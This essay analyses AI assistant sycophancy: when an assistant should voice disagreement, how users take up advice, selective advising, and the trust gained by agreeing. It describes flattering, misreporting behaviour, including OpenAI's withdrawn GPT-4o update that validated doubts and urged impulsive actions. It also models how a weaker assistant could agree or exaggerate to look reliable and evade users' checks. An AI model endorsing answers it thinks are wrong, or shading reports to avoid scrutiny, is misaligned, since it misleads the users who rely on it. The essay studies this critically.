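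Instructing a model is an easier remedy than training it, but instructions have had limited success. Telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect in Lee's experiment. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) tested a prompt that instructs models to weigh a disagreement by the evidence in the task and disregard the label on its source. The prompt helped when the other party only stated a different answer, but helped less when they also gave an argument. Ignoring an accurate label also discards useful information, since a real expert's opinion deserves more weight than a novice's.

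Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B by rewarding consistency instead of firmness. The model had to give probabilities that fit its own earlier estimates, whoever had expressed an opinion. In one version, its extra movement toward the user's opinion fell by about 90%, and its probabilities became more consistent. But it also began to move substantially toward third parties' opinions, which it had previously ignored. The training largely removed the favoritism toward the user but didn't settle how much anyone's opinion should count.

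## Which agreement rate gives the most accurate single decision

An assistant that disagrees with a caption writer about a date may correct an error or talk the writer out of the right date. The agreement rate that makes a single decision most accurate therefore depends on how often the assistant is right when it disagrees, and on whether users can tell when it is right.

### What disagreement adds

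Berger and colleagues give a formula for joint accuracy on questions with two possible answers. Let *a* be the user's accuracy, *b* the assistant's, *H* the uptake of correct advice and *F* the uptake of wrong advice. Then

joint accuracy = *ab* + *a*(1 − *b*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *a*)*bH*

The three terms correspond to the three ways to reach a correct decision. The user and the assistant can both be right from the start, a user who is right can reject wrong advice, or a user who is wrong can accept correct advice. The products are valid only if the user's and the assistant's errors are independent, but with real data we can use the observed shares instead.

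Berger and colleagues collected ten datasets containing over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos, judging news headlines and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time on average.

| Situation | Share of cases | How often users switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, user wrong | 21% | 34% |
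| AI wrong, user right | 13% | 20% |

In the remaining 66% of cases, the two agreed. These figures imply that users were right about 69% of the time on their own.

The rest of this calculation uses the published averages, but Berger and colleagues don't make it themselves. Out of 100 decisions, the AI's disagreement leads people to correct about 7.1 wrong answers (21 × 0.34) and to change 2.6 right answers to wrong ones (13 × 0.20). The net gain is 4.5 percentage points, which raises joint accuracy from 69% to about 73.5%.

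Berger and colleagues observed a smaller gain. Their estimates imply that advice raised users' accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong. Weighted by how often the AI was right or wrong, the net gain is about 3 points. One likely reason for the difference is that in four of the ten datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer uptake by comparing the groups. They counted uptake as zero when people with advice moved away from the AI's answer, which could make uptake look higher than it was. By either estimate, hearing the AI disagree helped on average.

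### Why the gain is small

Users with a 77% accurate AI were right 73.5% of the time, though they could have matched the AI by adopting every answer it gave. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that accuracy alone can't show why, because a team can improve either by taking more correct advice or by getting better at telling correct advice from wrong.

Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. Discrimination is how well users distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. Response bias is their general readiness to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. The formulas are

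discrimination = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

response bias = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Discrimination is zero if users adopt wrong advice as often as correct advice. A positive response bias means that they tend to reject advice.

The average uptake figures give a discrimination of about 0.43 and a response bias of about 0.63, so these users were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any. The next table shows what would happen if one of these values changed while the AI's answers stayed the same.

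| User | Uptake of correct advice | Uptake of wrong advice | Gain from advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 34% | 20% | 4.5 points |
| Same discrimination, no reluctance | 58% | 42% | About 7 points |
| Twice the discrimination, same reluctance | 42% | 15% | About 7 points |
| Adopts everything | 100% | 100% | 8 points |
| Perfect discrimination | 100% | 0% | 21 points |

Trusting the AI more would have helped the average user, but not on every task. On hotel reviews, where people had to spot fakes, users were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so following it more would have helped. On book reviews, users were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. More trust wouldn't have helped there, because users needed to recognize the few cases where the AI was right and they were wrong. Berger and colleagues found that explanations had no clear overall effect on this kind of discrimination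 or on response bias.

### Yielding at random

Now suppose that the assistant yields in some share *y* of its disagreements, chosen at random. When it yields, it can neither correct the user nor mislead them. The gain becomes

(1 − *y*) × (0.21*H* − 0.13*F*)

| Yielding rate | Agreement rate | Gain | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 4.5 points | 73.5% |
| 25% | 74.5% | 3.4 points | 72.4% |
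| 50% | 83% | 2.3 points | 71.3% |
| 75% | 91.5% | 1.1 points | 70.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 69% |

If an assistant hides a fixed share of its disagreements, regardless of the case, each additional one it hides changes accuracy by the same amount on average. The best share to hide is therefore either zero, if disagreement helps on average, or 100%, if it hurts.

Disagreement can make decisions less accurate when the user is much better than the assistant. Suppose the user is right 90% of the time, the assistant is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of every 100 questions, the assistant will be right in 6 disagreements and wrong in 36. At the same uptake rates, it would correct about 2 of the user's answers and spoil about 7. Always yielding would avoid this damage, but the user's decisions would then be no more accurate than without the assistant.

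This result depends on uptake staying the same when the assistant disagrees less often. If users paid more attention to rare disagreements, the higher uptake might offset the accuracy lost by sometimes yielding. But if the assistant yielded half the time, both uptake rates would have to double for it to be as accurate as one that never yields.

### When to speak up

An assistant doesn't have to yield at random, because it usually has some idea of which answers are doubtful. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's answer is right, given that the user disagrees. Speaking up corrects the user with probability *pH* and misleads them with probability (1 − *p*)*F*. It therefore improves accuracy, on average, if

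*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

With the average uptake figures, the threshold is 0.20/0.54, or 37%. If an assistant is right in 45 out of 100 disagreements and voices all of them, users will correct about 15 wrong answers and abandon 11 right ones. The assistant improves users' accuracy even though it is wrong more often than right, because users reject wrong advice more often than correct advice.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two uptake rates. It is 50% if users can't tell good advice from bad, because the rates are then equal, and zero if users judge advice perfectly. If a more hesitant tone made users half as likely to accept any advice, good or bad, speaking up would help less but the threshold would stay the same.

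The threshold rises above 50% only if users adopt wrong advice more readily than correct advice. Otherwise, if an assistant has taken the user's opinion into account and still thinks its own answer is more likely to be correct, it should say so. It has no accuracy-based reason to endorse an answer it thinks is probably wrong.

Below 50%, the assistant should think the user is probably right, and agreeing is ordinary updating rather than sycophancy. Between 37% and 50%, the user still benefits from hearing the assistant's original answer. The assistant could write, "I would have said 1869, but you may well be right." Below 37%, mentioning the original answer does more harm than good.

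Choosing well when to yield can make decisions much more accurate. In this invented example, the assistant is right in 19 of the 24 disagreements where it is more confident, but in only 2 of the other 10.

| What the assistant does | Agreement rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always speaks up | 66% | 4.5 points |
| Yields in 10 disagreements chosen at random | 76% | 3.2 points |
| Yields in the 10 where it is least likely to be right | 76% | 5.5 points |

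Two assistants with the same agreement rate can thus affect accuracy quite differently, so a developer who aimed for 76% would not know which effect their assistant had.

Selective yielding works only if the assistant's confidence helps show who is right when the user disagrees. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found that it often doesn't. In the study's trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players competed in teams with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When players and AI disagreed, choosing the answer by the AI's stated confidence did little better than chance. An assistant with confidence scores like these would yield almost at random, so it would do better to voice every disagreement.

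The 37% figure comes from averages over many tasks, and users' ability to tell good advice from bad may well be different when the assistant is unsure. The rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a user thinks a mole is harmless, and missing a cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. With the same uptake rates, the assistant should speak up if there is more than about a 6% chance that the mole is cancerous. If a question has more than two possible answers, the user and the assistant can both be wrong. The assistant should then speak up if its answer is more than *F*/*H* times (here, about 0.6 times) as likely to be right as the user's.

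### A much stronger assistant

Many of the AI systems in these datasets were small image classifiers or simple statistical models, and the one chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5. Current assistants are far more accurate on many questions. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, the user is still right 69% of the time, and their errors are independent. For every 100 questions, the assistant will be right in about 29 disagreements and wrong in 3 or 4.

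If uptake stays at 34% and 20%, the gain doubles to about 9.3 points. Yielding in half of all disagreements reduces that gain by 4.7 points instead of 2.3. The assistant is right in about 90% of its disagreements, so it will rarely have good reason to yield. Even so, joint accuracy only reaches 78%, because the user rejects about 19 correct answers in every 100 questions.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), whether the user alone, the AI alone or the two together perform best depends on how capable the AI is and how much its information overlaps with the user's. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the user 69%, it is hard to do better than following the AI unless the user is very good at spotting its errors.

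People may not always take so little advice, however. In the tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran, each team first agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI agents, with explanations, and gave a final answer. The first answers were right 42.8% of the time and the final ones 81.7%. A randomly chosen agent was right 59.4% of the time. When a team's first answer was wrong and an agent had the correct one, the team switched to it 94.4% of the time.

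These teams had advantages most users lack. They were experts, they could discuss the advice, and the organizers had chosen questions that neither people nor AI could easily answer alone. In about half of cases, they also had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, and people accept advice more easily when they have no competing belief. But if ordinary users adopted 94% of correct answers from the 95% assistant, they would be right at least 93% of the time, even if they also adopted every wrong one. Honest disagreement is more valuable when users adopt more of the advice they get, which strengthens the case against yielding.

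The tournament results also suggest that the model understates the harm of yielding. In the model, an endorsement only leaves the user's answer unchanged. When one agent endorsed a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time. Some of these questions may have had tempting wrong answers that misled both the team and the agent that endorsed its answer. But if the endorsement contributed to teams' failure to switch, a yielding assistant can also make users reject a correction from someone else.

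### Systems that choose when to advise

Several researchers have designed advisers that predict how a user will respond and give advice only when it is likely to help. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) also accounts for the time the user spends considering the advice. A radiologist who reconsiders a diagnosis loses time even if the AI is wrong. The paper's adviser estimates the chances that its answer is correct and that the user will accept it, and contradicts the user only if the expected benefit outweighs the lost time. Otherwise it withholds its advice, which counts in the model as recommending the user's own answer.

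If we add such a cost to the earlier threshold, and measure it as a fraction *k* of the harm from one wrong decision, speaking up is worthwhile when

*p* > (*F* + *k*) / (*F* + *H*)

If dealing with ten contradictions is as bad as making one wrong decision, *k* is 0.1, and the threshold rises from 37% to 56%. An assistant could then have reason to let a probable mistake stand. Reading one more sentence takes the caption writer almost no effort, so the threshold would barely change.

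Wolczynski and colleagues tested their selective adviser on data about heart disease, loans and staff departures, with simulated users. Conventional advisers, which aim for accuracy and comment on every case, lost the most value, sometimes even when they were more accurate than the user. In one heart disease simulation, the user was right 83% of the time and the conventional adviser 78%. It made the results worse even when the user's time wasn't counted, while the selective adviser either helped or avoided harm.

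The method can withhold advice from stubborn users who need it. If someone would accept only 10% of advice, right or wrong, and *k* is 0.1, the threshold reaches 100% and the adviser never speaks. One simulated doctor was right for 90% of men but only 60% of women, and was almost certain of every diagnosis. Such a doctor badly needs correcting, but the method is less likely to offer a correction because the doctor would probably reject it. Withholding advice may also be less neutral in a chat than in the model, since people in Cheng and colleagues' study of personal conflicts often took neutral replies as approval.

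*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested selective advice with 1,096 online workers. For each of 50 criminal defendants, workers estimated the risk that the defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. Depending on the condition, they saw an algorithm's estimate for none, some or all of the defendants. In the "learned" condition, workers saw this advice only if a second model, given their first estimate, predicted that the algorithm's would be better. The "ideal" condition used the true outcomes to show the advice only when the algorithm's estimate was in fact better. Higher scores in the table mean more accurate estimates.

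| When workers saw the advice | Score | How often they adopted it exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 31% |
| At random, about a third of the time | 0.755 | 68% |
| Learned, 37% of the time | 0.781 | 74% |
| Ideal | 0.825 | 72% |

The learned method significantly outperformed constant advice. With the learned method, workers wrongly classed fewer harmless defendants as high risk (23% instead of 38%), but they missed more defendants who went on to break their terms (51% instead of 42%).

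Workers were much more likely to adopt advice when they saw it less often. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect, and it is evidence against the assumption that uptake is fixed. Within the random condition, workers who happened to receive less advice also followed it more. But advice given only a third of the time would need three times the adoption rate to be adopted as often overall, and the rate of exact adoption only a little more than doubled. By this measure, random advice did worse than constant advice, and on a simpler measure of error the two tied. The experiment varied how often people received advice, not how often the adviser disagreed. An assistant that endorses wrong answers still gives advice every time, so people might not be more likely to follow its remaining disagreements just because they are rarer.

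*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) proposes a system that deliberately agrees with the user on some questions. It combines one model that imitates the user's judgment where the user feels sure with another that aims to be correct where the user feels unsure. In a simulated image-recognition task, joint accuracy was 75.1% with this system and 69.1% with a standard AI.

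The simulation probably understates the harm of agreement. Its users never take advice when they feel sure, so endorsing their confident mistakes does no harm. Real people sometimes do, as most of the confident but mistaken students did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Amin and colleagues also assume that agreeing with users on questions where they feel sure makes them more willing to follow advice on the others. Their combined system was itself right on 82.6% of images, compared with 69.9% for the standard AI, so part of the improvement may come from better advice rather than from agreement.

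*When not to help* (2025) considers an assistant whose advice is always right but who can withhold it. For a single decision, this assistant should always give its advice, so withholding it can only improve later decisions.

### Advice that users follow only partway

When an assistant recommends a plan with several steps, the user may follow the first step and ignore the next. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) models a user who follows the recommended plan with probability θ at each step and otherwise does what they usually do. This can change which plan the assistant should recommend. It doesn't change the recommendation for a single choice, because a better option is still better if the user takes it only some of the time.

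Their example is like a doctor deciding whether to try an unfamiliar treatment. The usual treatment is worth 0.50. The new one is worth 0.55 if the doctor also manages the next step correctly, but the way the doctor usually handles that step leads to a bad outcome. If the doctor follows each recommendation half the time, the expected value falls to 0.275, about half the value of the usual treatment. Recommending the new treatment is worthwhile only if the doctor follows more than 95% of recommendations.

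An assistant can have a good reason to support a user's plan even when it knows a better one. It can still tell the user about the better plan and explain that it works only if they carry out both steps. The model leaves out this option because it fixes the user's chance of following each step.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite a field study by Sun and colleagues in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm told workers which box to use for each order. Adjusting the recommendations that workers were likely to reject reduced rejections by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The workers were sometimes right because the algorithm didn't account for whether items could be folded or squashed. Moving the recommendations toward the workers' choices corrected some of these mistakes, so the study doesn't show that agreeing with users is useful when they are wrong.

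### Asking a second person

An alternative to improving how users respond to disagreement is to let someone else resolve it. Berger and colleagues propose the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI answer independently. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. The formula for joint accuracy is the same, except that the second person's accuracy replaces the first person's ability to judge advice.

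In the ten datasets, the second person chose the AI's answer in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, about twice the 34% rate at which people adopted it when they received it as advice. But the second person also chose the AI's answer in 53% of the disagreements where it was wrong, because people tend to find the same questions hard. Because the AI was right more often than wrong, the method was more accurate than advice by 4.45 points overall. It was more accurate in all ten datasets, although the difference on beer reviews was negligible.

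The comparison somewhat favors the tree over advice, because the tree uses a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. Giving advice to two people might have narrowed the gap. Using a second person is easier to justify for a cancer diagnosis than for a museum caption.

The method also needs a competent second person. On the hotel reviews, where people did little better than chance, some forms of AI advice with explanations beat the method by up to 6 points. Across the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, users did slightly worse with the method than with advice if the second person was among the weakest third, but 6 to 17 points better if the second person was among the strongest third. An organization could therefore reserve its best experts for the disagreements.

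In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used six datasets to compare the method with a majority vote among three people. The tree was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets. That shortfall matters more as assistants improve. With the assistant that is right 95% of the time and two people who are each right 69% of the time, the tree would be right about 88% of the time if their errors are independent. That is more accurate than advising a reluctant user (78%) but less accurate than advising someone as receptive as the trivia teams (93% or more).

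When the user and the AI disagree on a factual question, a reference work can break the tie. If it settled 99% of the disagreements in Berger and colleagues' data correctly, joint accuracy would rise from 69% to nearly 90%. Almost all the remaining errors would be ones the user and the AI shared, so no disagreement would prompt a check. An assistant that gives in to the user adds to these shared errors, because a caption writer who is told "yes, the twentieth century" has no reason to look up the date.

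## When disagreeing now costs influence later

A museum caption writer who has read five corrections from an AI assistant in a morning may skim the sixth, which could be about a misspelling of the largest donor's name. If the assistant had let some smaller points go, the writer might have read that one properly. So an assistant that voices every disagreement might serve the user less well over months, even if voicing each one is best for the decision at hand.

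There is some evidence that disagreeing now can reduce an assistant's influence later. People tend to rate assistants lower for disagreeing with them, and Lu and Yin found that a record of agreement made people more willing to follow a model later, at least when they knew nothing else about its accuracy. But agreeing to gain influence is only worthwhile if the added influence makes up for the mistakes the assistant leaves uncorrected.

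### How much influence agreement would have to buy

Suppose an assistant yields in a share *s* of its disagreements, chosen at random, and that the trust it gains multiplies the user's later uptake of all its advice, right or wrong, by *T*. Each disagreement it still voices then does *T* times as much good, but it voices only 1 − *s* times as many. Yielding therefore improves accuracy only if

(1 − *s*) × *T* > 1

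This condition comes from a simple calculation, not a published result. The table applies it to the average uptake figures from the previous section, 34% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice.

| Yielding rate | *T* must exceed | Uptake of correct advice must exceed | Uptake of wrong advice at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 37.8% | 22.2% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 45.3% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 2 | 68% | 40% |

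If the assistant yields in more than 66% of disagreements, no amount of trust can make up for it, because users would have to take more than 100% of its correct advice. More frequent use also counts toward *T*. If users brought the assistant 5% more questions and took 6% more of its advice, that would be just enough to offset yielding in a tenth of disagreements.

Yielding in a tenth of disagreements probably wouldn't produce an increase from 34% to 37.8%, because it hardly changes what the user sees. In the data behind those averages, people and AI agreed 66% of the time, and yielding would raise that only to 69.4%. Lu and Yin found a difference of half a standard deviation between a model that agreed 100% of the time and one that agreed 40% of the time. If the effect is proportional, an extra 3.4 points of agreement would produce about 0.03 standard deviations, which few users would notice.

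An assistant could instead agree more at first and speak up later. If it yields in half of its disagreements over the first 20 questions and in none over the next 80, uptake on those 80 has to rise by only an eighth, to about 38%, to make up for the early yielding. This is a better trade-off, but it works only if the user still trusts the assistant after the change. A user who judges the assistant by agreement will notice that it has become more argumentative. Lu and Yin also followed the effect of past agreement for only ten cases.

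Users may also trust an assistant so much at the start that agreeing with them can add little. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on an AI adviser from the beginning, and less once they had evidence that it was wrong. In their first experiment, where students learned the right answers, an assistant that was right half the time persuaded 77% of those it disagreed with on the first question and 54% on the fourth. All the assistants disagreed equally often, so those that lost influence lost it because of their errors. In a later experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%, and a good track record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

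Disagreement can lower trust for other reasons too. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that people who talked with a chatbot from their own political side trusted AI less afterward if it disagreed with them than if it agreed. But trust was also lower after a chatbot from the other side agreed with them. The researchers attribute the loss to the mismatch between the chatbot's political identity and its opinion, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

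### Which disagreements to give up

Yielding loses less benefit if the assistant can tell which of its disagreements are doubtful. With the average uptake figures, the benefit of voicing a disagreement is 0.34*p* − 0.20(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the assistant is right. This is zero at the 37% threshold for speaking up and rises steadily above it. The next table shows how much benefit is lost by giving up a tenth of all disagreements, depending on which tenth.

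| Disagreements given up | Share of the total benefit lost | Uptake of correct advice must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant 40% likely to be right | 1% | 34.4% |
| Assistant 50% likely to be right | 5% | 35.9% |
| Chosen at random (62% on average) | 10% | 37.8% |
| Assistant 90% likely to be right | 21% | 43.3% |

The loss in the first row is small because agreeing at that point is ordinary updating and hardly strategic. Endorsing an answer that the assistant is 90% sure is wrong causes about twice the loss of yielding at random.

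The importance of each disagreement matters in the same way, because *s* is the share of the benefit that the assistant gives up. Suppose one disagreement in ten matters ten times as much as each of the others. Letting the nine minor ones go loses nearly half the benefit, so uptake of correct advice would have to rise to about 65% to make up for it. If the important one matters a hundred times as much, uptake only has to rise to about 37%. The argument for saving corrections is therefore reasonable when the errors the assistant lets go are trivial, such as a missing comma.

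### Silence is different from "you're right"

An assistant can let a point it disagrees with pass without endorsing it, just as a good editor can leave a doubtful comma alone without marking it correct. This harms the user less than endorsing the point would.

In the running example, a user whose answer differs from the assistant's has a 37% chance of being right. If the assistant says "you're right" anyway, a user who thinks it is being honest will be 90% sure of the answer. If it stays silent and the user infers nothing from that, the user will remain 70% sure, which is still too confident but leaves more reason to look the date up. Silence also keeps the assistant's endorsements reliable. If it stays silent in half of its disagreements, its endorsements are still right 90% of the time, but if it yields in those cases, they are right less often.

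Silence only works if users don't mistake it for approval, and in Cheng and colleagues' study people often took neutral replies as approval. An assistant that edits a caption's grammar could avoid this by adding, "I haven't commented on the dates." If it stayed silent whenever it disagreed and only then, an attentive user would soon learn to treat silence as an objection.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

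*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how an AI's silence affects its later influence. The 455 participants, all in the US, made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and then made a final choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

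One group received AI advice on every decision. On two of the third to sixth decisions, the AI recommended a good option other than the one the participant had chosen. The researchers had told the other group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, and this group saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions from the same four. The experiment therefore compares disagreement with silence, and the AI did not endorse a bad choice in either group.

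On the last two decisions, the AI treated both groups alike, always recommending a good option the participant had not picked. The table shows how often people switched to it. "Experts" are the roughly 30% of participants who rated their own financial skills highest.

| Participants | AI had always advised | AI had sometimes given no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
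| Others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Silence had significantly different effects on the two groups, though the decrease among the others was not significant by itself. How expert people felt predicted how they responded to silence, but their actual accuracy on the earlier decisions did not.

Occasional silence from the AI seems to have kept experts from becoming less willing to accept its advice. When their first choice was poor, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time before the two groups' treatment diverged and 41% afterward. Among experts who sometimes received none, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tires people who are confident in their own judgment. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 percentage points of the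 15-point difference in acceptance.

For the experts, *T* in the earlier condition was about 1.4, so the gain in later influence would make up for withholding up to 28% of equally useful disagreements. The AI had withheld advice on a third of the first six decisions, slightly too many for random silence to improve accuracy even for the experts. For the others, *T* was about 0.93, so silence reduced accuracy both by withholding useful disagreements and by weakening the influence of later ones. An assistant that avoided useless interruptions could do better, particularly with confident users.

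The researchers found no sign that the decline happened because repeated disagreement annoyed the experts, which would have supported the argument for strategic agreement. Among the 55 experts who always received advice, the number of earlier disagreements did not predict how often they accepted advice at the end. Acceptance fell to 38% among those who had encountered three or fewer disagreements and to 46% among those who had encountered more. Among the other participants who always received advice, those who had encountered more disagreements later accepted more advice.

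This test is weaker than the main experiment. The number of disagreements depended partly on the participants' own choices. People who chose badly received more corrections, and they may also have been more willing to accept help. With only 55 experts, the estimate is also imprecise. The effect of each additional disagreement could have been anywhere from cutting the odds of acceptance by about 40% to raising them by about 65%. The result is evidence against a very large penalty for disagreement, but it doesn't rule out one large enough to matter.

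### Three weeks with an agreeable or challenging assistant

Fifteen minutes of financial decisions may be a poor guide to months of use. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial with 1,364 Americans. Over three weeks, participants in three groups had twelve conversations with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. A fourth group had no assistant. The researchers chose personal situations in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

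People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than those with the other two, found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterward and said they were more likely to act on the advice. They also became almost as inclined to ask the assistant for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. These results fit the idea that agreement increases an assistant's influence, but they don't show that it makes the assistant's corrections more influential, because people can easily intend to follow advice that supports what they already meant to do. The study did not measure *T*, which would have required all three assistants to give the same unwelcome advice at the end of the three weeks.

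Of the measures taken after each conversation, only feeling understood increased over the three weeks. If agreement built up trust that an assistant could use later, willingness to act on its advice should have grown too. The assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations, which may have limited any growth.

The trial also gives little sign that people abandon an assistant that challenges them. About 16% of participants with an assistant did not finish all twelve conversations, and the rate did not differ significantly between the three assistants. But participants received a bonus for finishing, which ordinary users don't. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three styles and pick one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than others to say that their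 choice gave the most useful advice.

Using the sycophantic assistant also made people slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, though they did not spend less time with others. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral assistant.

### Why agreement makes a source look reliable

Even if strategic agreement doesn't help users, it may help the company that provides the assistant. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows why with a model of news outlets. Readers in the model are unsure how good an outlet is, and they reasonably infer that it is better when its reports match what they already expected.

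Suppose a user is 80% sure of their answers to a set of two-choice questions, and is right 80% of the time. A perfect source will agree with them on 80% of the questions, and an honest source that is right 70% of the time will agree on 62%. If the user initially thinks a source is equally likely to be either kind, one agreement raises their probability that it is perfect to 56%, and one contradiction lowers it to 34%. The weaker source can therefore improve its reputation by agreeing more. To agree as often as the perfect source, it would have to endorse the user's answer in nearly half of the cases where its own evidence contradicts that answer (18 out of 38).

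Gentzkow and Shapiro found that this kind of slant can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets. Their model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence of the truth, and they argue that competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce it.

### How checking changes the incentive

In Cheng and Reshidi's model, where answers are numbers, a weak assistant imitates a better one by exaggerating rather than agreeing. The user and the assistant start with the same expectation, and the assistant then receives a noisy signal of the truth. Its honest estimate moves from the expectation toward the signal by a share β, which is larger when the signal is more precise. If the user expects 100 and the signal is 140, an honest assistant with a β of 0.97 will answer 138.8, while one with a β of 0.3 will answer 112. More reliable assistants therefore give answers further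 from the user's expectation, so a weak assistant that stays close to it reveals its weakness.

The company advertises the higher β but knows that its model has a lower one in this user's field. The user doesn't know which kind of model produced the answer. Let *t* be the distance from the user's expectation to the model's honest estimate, *r* the distance to the answer it reports, and α the chance that the user checks that answer and learns the truth. The company wants to minimize

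loss = mismatch + *D* × average of α + average of [α × (*r* − *t*)²] / 2*v*

The mismatch is a statistical measure of how much the spread of the model's answers differs from that of a model as good as advertised. The second term is the damage from checks on a weaker model even if it reports honestly, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. *D* is the average damage per check. The third term is the additional damage from distorting the answer. *v* is the uncertainty that a model as good as advertised would still have.

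When users check every answer at the same rate, the second term is the same whatever the company does. It then gains by stretching the model's answers away from the user's expectation, so that they look like those of a better model. With the β values above, which Cheng and Reshidi use for an illustration, the honest answer of 112 becomes:

| Share of answers the user checks | Answer the company prefers |
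|---|---|
| None | 121.6 |
| A quarter | 114.3 |
| All | 112.7 |

More checking reduces the exaggeration but never fully removes it. A small exaggeration makes the model look noticeably more reliable, while the damage if a check exposes it is tiny, because that damage grows with the square of the exaggeration.

If users mainly check surprising answers, a company that has advertised a very precise model benefits greatly from avoiding checks by agreeing, because each check is very damaging. In the illustration, a single check on an honest answer from the weaker model could typically reduce confidence in the advertised quality from 99% to less than 1%. When the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer toward a quarter for a surprising one, the best policy shifts about 85% of answers toward the user's view. It exaggerates the rest, which are surprising enough that users will check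 them at nearly the full rate anyway.

The two models reach different conclusions about imitation because they concern different kinds of question. On a yes-or-no question, a weak source contradicts a well-informed user too often, so agreeing makes it look better. On a numerical question, its answers stay too close to the user's expectation, so sycophancy helps the source only by avoiding checks. Neither model shows that an AI company reasons this way. Cheng and Reshidi also expect the incentive to fade when an AI model is nearly as good in the user's field as the company advertises.

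Some evidence suggests that people check surprising answers more. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants spent much less time on an AI's suggestion and explanation when the suggestion confirmed their first choice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants said they checked AI answers selectively, and 38% said they always checked them. Some checked when an answer seemed wrong or strange. People also check for reasons other than surprise. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% said that high stakes made them double-check. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they checked only answers that seemed obviously false.

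### The update OpenAI withdrew

A developer can also end up with an over-agreeable assistant by rewarding replies that users like. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

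The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

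Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests and let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user tests look good.

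OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help when users discover mistakes or tire of flattery, but it won't help a caption writer who never learns that the date was wrong and may therefore stay satisfied for years. Undiscovered mistakes are a different problem from demand for flattery, since people don't seem to want much more agreement than ordinary assistants already give.

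### What users and developers can change

Users can make sycophancy less rewarding by checking some of the answers they like, and picking those answers at random works better than waiting for one to seem odd. In the running example, about 2 of every 20 endorsements from an honest assistant will be wrong, compared with 4 or 5 from one that yields in half of its disagreements. Twenty checks are too few to tell the two apart reliably, and few people would do even that many. A developer could measure the error rate precisely by combining a few checks from each of thousands of users.

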